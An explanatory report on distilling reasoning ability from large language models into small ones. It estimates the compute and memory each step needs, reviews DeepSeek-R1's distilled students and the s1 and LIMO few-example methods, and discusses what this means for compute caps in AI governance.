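# Distilling frontier AI capabilities into small models with modest compute

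## What distillation is and how its computation is counted

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the output of a stronger and usually larger model, the teacher. Engineers first used it to shrink models so they would run faster and more cheaply. Since January 2025, it has also given small language models much of the skill of far larger ones at mathematics, programming and other multi-step work, using a tiny fraction of the computation that went into the larger models.

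That last development also matters to governments, because several proposals for controlling dangerous AI would cap the computation that anyone may use to train a model. These proposals assume that a dangerous model needs a large cluster of specialised chips, which is hard to hide because it fills a building, draws as much power as a town, and uses chips from a handful of suppliers. Distillation challenges this assumption. If a group with two servers can copy what a giant cluster produced, a cap might stop the giant cluster and still miss the copy. The size of this risk depends largely on how much computation each step takes and who has already paid for it.

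### From text to a trained model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. Common words are single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the example of "cryptocurrency", which splits into "crypt", "ocur" and "rency", and says that a model's vocabulary, the set of tokens it can use, usually contains 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program then uses a selection rule to pick one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

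The probabilities depend on the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts. Small language models have a few billion parameters, and the largest have over a trillion.

Training comes in stages. The first, pretraining, uses trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token a little more probable. The aim is to reduce the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred, so bad guesses add much more to it. The resulting base model continues text fluently but is not very good at following instructions.

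Post-training is all the training a model receives after pretraining. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes several forms, two of which matter most here. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining objective but uses a much smaller set of questions with good answers, which the model learns to reproduce token by token. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes several attempts at a problem rather than copying a given answer. A program checks the final result or runs the code, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

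Models with this second kind of training tend to write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace can run to thousands of tokens. Learning to produce good traces through reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, because each attempt of several thousand tokens is only marked right or wrong, and a weak model gets almost every attempt at a hard problem wrong. A trace from a model that already solves such problems gives the student a target at every token. This largely explains why copying reasoning takes so much less compute than discovering it.

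### Teacher and student

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. On a test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. The small network made only 74 errors when they also trained it to match the probabilities that the large one assigned to each digit. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) extended the method from single predictions to whole sentences by training a translation model on translations produced by its teacher model. Their best student model ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality.

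Much of the recent distillation of reasoning follows Kim and Rush. A developer gives the teacher a set of problems, collects its traces, usually discards those that end in a wrong answer, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Van Duijn and colleagues show that this is mathematically the same as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Without the teacher's probabilities, the developer has only the token the teacher wrote, so the target puts all its weight on that token and the loss becomes the usual −log p. Matching the full probabilities requires closer access to the teacher, but anyone with the text can train on it using standard software, and from the outside the run looks like any other fine-tuning job.

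### Counting operations

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the estimates that are now standard. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. So:

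- training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- generation FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens written

For example, a student with 3 billion parameters might be trained on 100,000 reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens each, or 500 million tokens in total. One pass through them takes 6 × 3 billion × 500 million, or 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Fine-tuning often repeats the set a few times, and three passes take 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

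The formula uses active parameters because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many parallel blocks. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, counts only the parameters that each token uses in such models. A teacher with 30 billion active parameters would therefore need 2 × 30 billion × 500 million, or 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, to generate the same 500 million tokens, whatever its total size. If only one trace in four passes checking, the developer has to generate four times as much text, which raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

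These formulas are approximate, but they are accurate enough to tell whether a job will take an afternoon or a year. They leave out most of the computation for attention, the part of the model that draws on earlier text, and that computation grows with the length of the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, puts the omission at typically under 10% for the models it covers. Long reasoning traces make it larger. On the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, attention adds a fraction to the counted computation roughly equal to the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. For a width of 4,096, this comes to about 10% at 5,000 tokens and 65% at 32,000. The factor of 6 also varies with the design of the model, and *Hugging Carbon* gives a range of 5 to 8.

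### Fitting the model in memory

A small group also needs chips with enough memory to hold the model. For a mixture-of-experts model, this depends on the total number of parameters, because the next token may use any of the experts. A parameter takes 2 bytes at 16-bit precision, 1 byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, so it should need about 30 GB at 8 bits and 15 GB at 4 bits. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, gives the actual sizes as 34 GB and 18 GB. Compressed models tend to need slightly more memory than this calculation predicts because they keep some parts at higher precision.

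Training takes far more room. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing memory use, itemises the 16 bytes per parameter that full training needs with Adam, the usual optimisation algorithm:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, meaning the size and direction of the correction
- 12 bytes for bookkeeping: a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of past gradients, at 4 bytes each

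*SlideDP* (2026) gives the same total for full fine-tuning, plus working memory that grows with the length of the text and the number of examples in each batch. Before working memory, the 3-billion-parameter student needs 48 GB, which fits in the 80 GB of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. A 32-billion-parameter student needs 512 GB, more than the combined 480 GB of six H100s.

Reinforcement learning needs even more memory, because the model has to generate text while it trains. A model of 1.7 billion parameters needs 27 GB by the 16-byte rule, but *What Broke & Why* puts the actual requirement at around 50 GB, including working memory and the software that generates the text.

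The best-known way to reduce the memory and computation needed for training is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Most of the gradients and optimizer state are then no longer needed. LoRA saves less computation than memory because the frozen parameters are still used in every forward pass.

### A yardstick of sixteen chips

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real training runs fall well short of that peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a competent team. A cluster of 16 H100s, the limit that one draft treaty sets for unmonitored hardware, then delivers

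16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second,

or 3.8 × 10²¹ a week and about 2 × 10²³ a year. Physically this is two standard servers. Their combined memory is 1,280 GB, so full fine-tuning on them tops out somewhere below 80 billion parameters.

The three passes of fine-tuning in the example above take about 70 minutes on such a cluster. Generating the teacher's 500 million tokens would take about 80 minutes in theory, but longer in practice. Chips usually reach a lower share of their peak speed when they generate text, because each step has to fetch the parameters from memory to produce only a few tokens.

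### The three bills

Producing a distilled language model of this kind takes computation at three stages: pretraining the base model from which the student starts, generating the training text with the teacher, and fine-tuning the student. Much confusion comes from quoting the computation for one stage as if it were the total.

A real base model gives a sense of the proportions. SmolLM3 is an open model with 3 billion parameters from the company Hugging Face, and van Duijn and colleagues give its pretraining data as 11.2 trillion tokens. With SmolLM3 as the student and the invented training set from above, the bills look like this:

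| Bill | What it pays for | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pretraining | 3 billion parameters, 11.2 trillion tokens | 2.0 × 10²³ | about a year |
| Teacher's generation | 30 billion active parameters, 500 million tokens | 3 × 10¹⁹ | about 80 minutes |
| Student's fine-tuning | 3 billion parameters, 500 million tokens, three passes | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | about 70 minutes |

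Training the base model takes about 3,500 times as much computation as generating the traces and fine-tuning on them combined. A developer who downloads the base model and a ready-made set of traces only has to do the fine-tuning, which takes about an hour on two servers. This is why the training cost of a reasoning model can be in the tens of dollars.

The evidence suggests that a hidden group would lose by skimping on pretraining compute and trying to make up the difference in post-training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested the whole training sequence on chess, where the models were small enough to vary every stage. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning traces, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. For a given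 model size, more pretraining led to better play after fine-tuning. How well a model had learned to predict human moves also forecast its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. They saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning with a 1-billion-parameter language model, which they had pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Post-training therefore seems to build on the base model rather than replace it, though these models are tiny, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact slope.

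A fourth part of the computation is training the teacher, which the distiller almost never has to do. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) examines how including it changes the comparison with ordinary training. The study trained students from scratch on their teachers' probabilities, using models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and counted the computation used to train the student, run the teacher and train the teacher. When the teacher already existed, distillation beat ordinary training up to a certain amount of computation, which grew with the size of the student. When the teacher's training was counted and the teacher was used for only one student, ordinary training always did better.

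The students in that study had no pretrained base and were judged on next-token prediction rather than problem-solving, so the exact thresholds do not carry over to reasoning models, but the way of counting computation does. Distillation takes little computation for the person doing it because someone else has already trained the teacher. A hidden programme that relies on distillation can therefore copy only capabilities that others have already built and that it can access.

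The most powerful teacher is not always the best one to copy. Busbridge and colleagues found that beyond a certain point a better teacher produced a worse student, apparently because the student could no longer imitate it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar effect with reasoning traces: small students can learn more from a modest teacher's short traces than from a frontier model's elaborate ones. This helps a group with sixteen chips, since a smaller teacher with shorter traces also takes less compute to run.

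## DeepSeek-R1 and its six distilled models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, together with six much smaller models that it had fine-tuned on reasoning traces like R1's. These six remain the standard example of copying a larger model's abilities with modest compute. DeepSeek published the training method and the scores. For comparison, it also trained one of the same base models to reason without a teacher.

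### The recipe

DeepSeek-AI started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained this model by reinforcement learning alone to produce R1-Zero. At each step, the model tried each of 32 questions with checkable answers 16 times. Over 10,400 steps, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew longer, and it checked its work and changed its approach more often. The traces were also hard to read and mixed languages.

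DeepSeek built R1 to keep R1-Zero's reasoning ability while making the output readable. The company fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable traces, applied reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to write a far larger set of examples. It then fine-tuned the base model on that larger set and finished with more reinforcement learning. The six distilled models were trained on the same larger set, so their traces came from an unfinished version of R1, although people call them copies of R1. They also didn't get R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

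The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, lists 804,745 samples in the set, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning samples. DeepSeek collected problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, had the model attempt each one several times, and kept only the correct attempts. A program marked the answers that could be checked by rule, and DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose chat model, compared the rest with a reference solution. DeepSeek then threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

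The other 200,000 or so samples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and many came from V3's fine-tuning data. For some of these samples, V3 wrote a trace before the answer, but not for greetings such as "hello". Human annotators checked the results.

The average sample is 5,355 tokens long, but programming samples average 7,436 and general ones only 1,420. Mathematics and programming therefore make up about 92% of the 4.3 billion tokens, and the students were trained mostly on worked contest problems.

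DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models on this set for two to three epochs, or passes through the data. Four were Qwen models from Alibaba: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialise in mathematics, and the general base models Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The other two were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the latter of which Meta had already post-trained. Alibaba and Meta had already paid for the far costlier pretraining. The runs used batches of 64 samples, so each epoch took about 12,600 updates. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve the students substantially, but left it out to show what distillation could do by itself.

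DeepSeek faces US claims that R1 itself learned from American models' outputs. The company acknowledges that web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not intentionally add such text in the final phase of pretraining.

### The scores

DeepSeek reported four main benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 problems with whole-number answers, and each problem is worth 3.3 points. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, many of them easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and LiveCodeBench has recent programming-contest problems. Each score is the share of attempts that succeeded, based on 64 attempts per question on AIME and GPQA, 16 on MATH-500 and 8 on LiveCodeBench.

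DeepSeek's comparison of the distilled models omits their original base models, so a before-and-after comparison needs scores from other papers. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, measured about 60% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family as the distilled Qwen models, but with ordinary post-training. Differences in test settings make both comparisons rough.

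| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
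| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, undistilled | 18.9 | 83.1 (MATH) | 49.0 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, undistilled | – | about 60 | – | – |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading commercial models of 2024, on both mathematics tests. DeepSeek rightly called this remarkable, but the same student scored only 33.8% on GPQA, where random guessing among four options gets 25%, and about half of GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench. The 7-billion-parameter student's score was 95% of the teacher's on MATH-500 but only 57% of the teacher's on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA it only matched the undistilled 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The small models most easily acquired skill at mathematics problems with short, checkable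 answers.

The 32-billion-parameter student came closest to the teacher for its size, with 91% of R1's AIME score and 87% of its scores on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. It has about a twentieth of R1's parameters, so it is far easier to fit in memory. But it doesn't save much computation per token, because it uses all 32 billion parameters for each token and R1 uses 37 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better overall. The two students near 8 billion parameters also scored alike, although their base models came from different companies, so the method does not seem to depend on anything specific to Qwen.

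Extra computation at inference can partly make up for a student's weakness. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter student's score on AIME rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, above R1's score for a single attempt. This works for problems with one short answer, where different attempts can produce the same result. It is less clear that it works for a long program or a plan.

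The AIME scores probably overstate the distilled models' ability somewhat. DeepSeek took its mathematics problems from competitions before 2023 and removed text that shared ten-token sequences with the tests, but it admits that this cannot catch paraphrases. It also had no control over the data Alibaba and Meta had used to train their base models. Scores on later contests are lower. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) measured the distilled Llama 8B at about 34% on AIME 2025, and *LOCKS* (2026), a paper on faster processing of long texts, measured the distilled Qwen 32B at 53.3% on AIME 2026 in a single run.

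These are drops of 16 and 19 points. Differences between the contests and test settings may explain some of the drop, because scores also vary for models unrelated to DeepSeek's recipe. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports 62.5%, 45.8% and 55.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek measured R1 at 75% on AIME 2025, only five points below its 2024 score, so R1 may have handled new problems better than the models distilled from it.

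### The fine-tuning bill

The average length makes the computation easy to work out. Two epochs over 4.3 billion tokens come to 8.6 billion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter student needed about

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 8.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of its peak does that in three days, or in four and a half if the run lasts three epochs. The other sizes scale in proportion:

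| Student | FLOP, two epochs | Time on 16 H100s | Memory at 16 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.4 hours | 24 GB |
| 7 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 16 hours | 112 GB |
| 14 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 32 hours | 224 GB |
| 32 billion | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 512 GB |
| 70 billion | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 6.6 days | 1,120 GB |

Attention adds perhaps a tenth to the compute at the average trace length, and more on the longest traces. Even so, the two servers could train all six students one after another in about two weeks.

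Memory is a tighter limit than time. The 7-billion-parameter student needs at least two H100s and the 32-billion one at least seven, which in practice means a full server of eight. The 70-billion student takes up 1,120 of the two servers' combined 1,280 GB, leaving 10 GB per chip as working memory for processing samples of up to 32,768 tokens. A competent team could probably manage this by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, which would slow training, or could use LoRA.

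Generating the samples took more compute than fine-tuning any of the students. DeepSeek used about 5,000 GPU-hours on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, to create its supervised data, equivalent to 13 days on 16 chips. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student took roughly 1,200 GPU-hours. The usual formula for generation gives only about 220 GPU-hours for 4.3 billion tokens from a model with 37 billion active parameters. Discarded attempts and slow generation presumably account for most of the difference, so estimates of this kind are best treated as minimums.

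A hidden programme that wanted only these six students would incur none of these costs, because DeepSeek published their weights, along with R1's, for anyone to download. But it released only a sample of the training data, so a group that wanted to repeat the recipe with a better teacher or for a different skill would have to find or generate its own traces.

### The same model without a teacher

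If small models can learn to reason by reinforcement learning, a group with limited compute might not need a teacher model. DeepSeek tested this on Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its 32-billion-parameter distilled model. It trained Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science questions, using essentially the R1-Zero method. The resulting model scored about the same as QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, and worse than the distilled model on every benchmark. The distilled model led by 2.7 points on MATH-500, 7 on GPQA, 17 on LiveCodeBench and nearly 26 on AIME, where it scored 72.6% and the reinforcement-learning model scored 47.0%.

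DeepSeek concluded that distilling a stronger model into a small one works very well, whereas training a small model with large-scale reinforcement learning takes enormous computing power and may still produce a worse model. It also concluded that, although distillation is economical and effective, going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The second conclusion matters more for a programme that relies on distillation, because the distilled models all scored below R1 on single attempts.

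Whether the run's computing power was enormous depends on the comparison. Ten thousand steps of 512 answers make about 5 million answers. Assuming they averaged 5,000 tokens each, the model wrote about 26 billion tokens. Each token takes about 10 FLOP per parameter: 2 to write it, 2 to run it through a reference copy that keeps the model from drifting, and 6 to learn from it. The total is around 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, five times what distilling the same model took. On 16 H100s, that would take 15 days in theory and a good deal longer in practice, because generation is slow. A patient group with two servers could still attempt it. A bigger problem is that the resulting model was worse than the distilled one in DeepSeek's tests.

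DeepSeek had mixed results with reinforcement learning on smaller models. In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, answers became longer and more repetitive without any meaningful gain on AIME. But a run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Alibaba released that base model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its pretraining data could hardly have included traces from such models. Reinforcement learning can evidently work on a small model if the base is suited to the subject. The distilled Qwen 7B scored higher, at 55.5%, though it used a newer base.

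The comparison at 32 billion parameters is only partly fair. Both versions share a base model, but the distilled one also benefited from a 671-billion-parameter model and the reinforcement learning that had gone into it, and the 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP includes none of that compute. Methods have also improved. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, a later reinforcement-learning method, with one distilled from R1, and found the DAPO model better. The distilled model already scored above 90% on those tests, so they had little room to show a difference. Still, DeepSeek's result no longer supports a general rule that distillation works better than reinforcement learning. It shows that distillation was the easier route in early 2025 for anyone with access to a strong teacher.

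### Adding ability or drawing it out

A higher score can mean that a student has learned to solve problems it never could before, or that it now solves every time problems it used to solve one time in fifty. The difference would matter to a hidden group because in the second case most of the ability was already in the base model it downloaded.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its reinforcement-learning version. The training had made correct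 answers more frequent but narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that the distilled Qwen 7B solved more problems than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts they tested. They concluded that the teacher's traces had given the distilled model ways of reasoning that the base model lacked.

A model could pass such tests by luck. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's successful traces on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one trace contained a valid derivation. Reinforcement learning showed the same pattern on programming tests, where a lucky guess is close to impossible.

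Kim and colleagues looked for the reason and gave the two notions definitions. If a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ in one attempt, then

- accuracy is the average of pᵢ over all problems
- capability at k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

The two can move in opposite directions. In their example, one model solves two problems 90% of the time and a third 0.3% of the time, while another solves each of the three 50% of the time. The first model has higher accuracy, 60% against 50%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the second is almost certain to solve all three, while the first has only a 54% chance of solving the third.

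They then compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: the base model, DeepSeek's distilled student, and a student of their own. To pass on a teacher's style of reasoning without any new mathematics, they fine-tuned their student on correct solutions from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, using only problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. This student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its advantage over the base model vanished with many attempts. DeepSeek's student kept its lead. On AIME 2025, it solved 70.0% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the base model, and doubling the base model's attempts did not help. Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation extends capability only when it brings new knowledge, and that reasoning patterns alone improve only accuracy.

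The observation is sound, but the explanation is less certain. The scores of 70.0% and 56.7% come from a 30-problem contest, so the gap is four problems, although MATH-500 showed a similar pattern. The two students also differed in more than knowledge. DeepSeek's was trained on 800,000 samples, while Kim and colleagues' was trained on fewer than 30,000, from a different teacher and on easier problems. Practice on hard problems, or just more practice, might explain the gap as well as new facts do. Kim and colleagues point out that they tested only small models and only mathematics.

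They also found evidence that reinforcement learning may be more than selection. Fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 0.8 points, while fine-tuning it on correct answers from its reinforcement-trained version raised the score by 11.6. The reinforcement-trained model's answers were evidently better training data, even though they were no longer than the base model's and contained fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively".

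A teacher has less to add to newer base models, at least in contest mathematics. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) tested three base models on AIME 2026, and they solved between 90.0% and 96.7% of the problems when given 32 attempts at each. One of them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, solved 29 of the 30 problems with only about 3 billion active parameters. Blind guessing would solve about 3% in 32 attempts. The evidence suggests that DeepSeek's samples added ability to the small models of 2024, but that the same samples would mostly make a 2026 base model more reliable at what it can already do.

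### Small reasoning models since

The scores that impressed people in January 2025 are now ordinary. By November 2025, *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) had introduced VibeThinker-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that beat R1 on AIME 2025 and cost under $8,000 to develop, a figure that almost certainly excludes pretraining. In January 2026, *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) presented a distilled model with 4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of R1's size, that scored 88.5% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025, compared with R1's 79.8% and 75%.

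Qwen 3.8 27B, which fits on a single H100 and which *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) dates to August 2026, solved 28 of 30 AIME problems in a comparison in *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026). The original R1 solved 14. DeepSeek measured much higher scores for R1 on other AIME papers, so the test settings may have disadvantaged the older model. AIME is now nearly useless for ranking models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists large open-weight models at 97% to 99% on the 2026 paper, and at 87% to 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, where R1 scored 71.5%.

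Small models still lag on questions that depend on stored facts. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on 3,600 questions from 72 academic fields. At its highest effort setting, the model averaged 45%, scoring 77% in mathematics and 21% in aquaculture.

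## Reasoning from about a thousand examples: s1 and LIMO

Within weeks of R1's release, two academic groups reported that about a thousand examples could replace most of DeepSeek's 800,000, at least for teaching mathematics to a good 32-billion-parameter student model. Fine-tuning on so few examples takes minutes on two servers, which is far too little computation for any compute cap to apply. How much this helps a hidden programme depends on whether the method works on other student models and on new tests.

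### s1: 1,000 questions out of 59,000

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, began with 59,029 questions, mostly mathematics problems from existing collections. For each one they obtained a reasoning trace and an answer from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model that showed users its traces. They then cut the pool in three stages:

- **Quality.** Dropping questions on which Google's service had returned an error left 54,116. Dropping badly formatted ones left 51,581.
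- **Difficulty.** They ran two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on every question and removed any that either model solved. This left 24,496.
- **Diversity.** They sorted the questions by subject, then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring those with long traces, until they had 1,000.

The group did not require a trace to have a correct answer, and by its own grading, only a little over half of the final traces did.

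The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already given ordinary post-training. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned it for five passes, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The 1,000 samples hold 4.7 million tokens, so the run needed about

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4.7 × 10⁶ × 5 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

At 40% of peak speed, this computation would take 12 minutes, so the chips actually ran at about 18%. DeepSeek used nearly 400 times as much computation to fine-tune a student model of the same size.

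Collecting the traces probably took more computation than the training did. Google has not published the size of its model, but a teacher with 37 billion active parameters, like R1, would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to write 4,700 tokens for each of the 59,029 questions. That is more than four times as much as fine-tuning took, though in theory the same chips could do it in an hour.

s1 also introduced budget forcing, which controls how long the model reasons at inference. To extend a trace, the program deletes the end marker when the model produces it and adds "Wait" in its place. The model then continues reasoning and often rechecks its work. To cut a trace short, the program inserts the marker itself, and the model has to answer.

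| Model | Training samples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the student before training | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | not published | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

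On MATH-500, s1 scored within about a point of DeepSeek's student. On AIME, it closed roughly two-thirds of the gap between its base model and that student. Budget forcing accounts for 6.7 points of the AIME gain, or two of the 30 problems.

To test their selection of 1,000 questions, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same student model on other sets of questions. A random 1,000 gave 36.7% on AIME, against 50.0% for the selected 1,000. The 1,000 questions with the longest traces did well on GPQA, at 59.6%, but worse overall. The full pool of 59,000 gave 53.3% on AIME, but training took 394 H100-hours instead of 7.

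The experiment can't rule out that the other 58,000 examples help. The 95% confidence interval for the full pool's advantage on AIME ran from −13 to +20 points. A Qwen model could already solve nearly half of the pool's questions, so the experiment didn't test training on 59,000 hard ones. Gemini, the teacher, scored about 60% on AIME, so a student at 53% or 57% had little left to learn from it. The group later collected new traces from R1 for the same 1,000 questions and called the resulting models s1.1.

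### LIMO and the knowledge already in the base model

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, got a similar result with 817 examples and proposed an explanation. They started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and removed those that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve in a few attempts. From the rest, they kept only problems that R1 and other strong reasoning models often got wrong. Solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several models, including R1. The group read the correct solutions, identified what the good ones had in common, and picked those that explained each step and included frequent checks.

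After fine-tuning on these examples, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024, from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH-500 and from 48.0% to 66.7% on GPQA. It also improved on Chinese-language exams, although the training set contained no Chinese problems. With samples capped at 16,384 tokens, one pass through the set takes at most 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or seven minutes on 16 H100s.

Selecting the examples took much more computation than training on them. If the 7-billion-parameter model generated 1,000 tokens on each of 10 million problems, the first filter alone would take 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, over 50 times as much as a training pass. LIMO needs less computation for training partly because it uses computation, and a good deal of human reading, to select the examples beforehand.

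Ye and colleagues call their explanation the Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis. They argue that a model that has learned enough mathematics in pretraining needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it, and room to reason at length. If they are right, the number of examples a model needs depends on what it already knows and how good the demonstrations are, not on how hard the problems are.

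LIMO's best evidence is a comparison of two base models. LIMO trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design, on the same 817 examples. The older model reached 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500, against 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer one. The older model therefore gained at most 10 points on AIME, while the newer one gained 40. Alibaba had improved the pretraining data between the two, particularly in mathematics and code.

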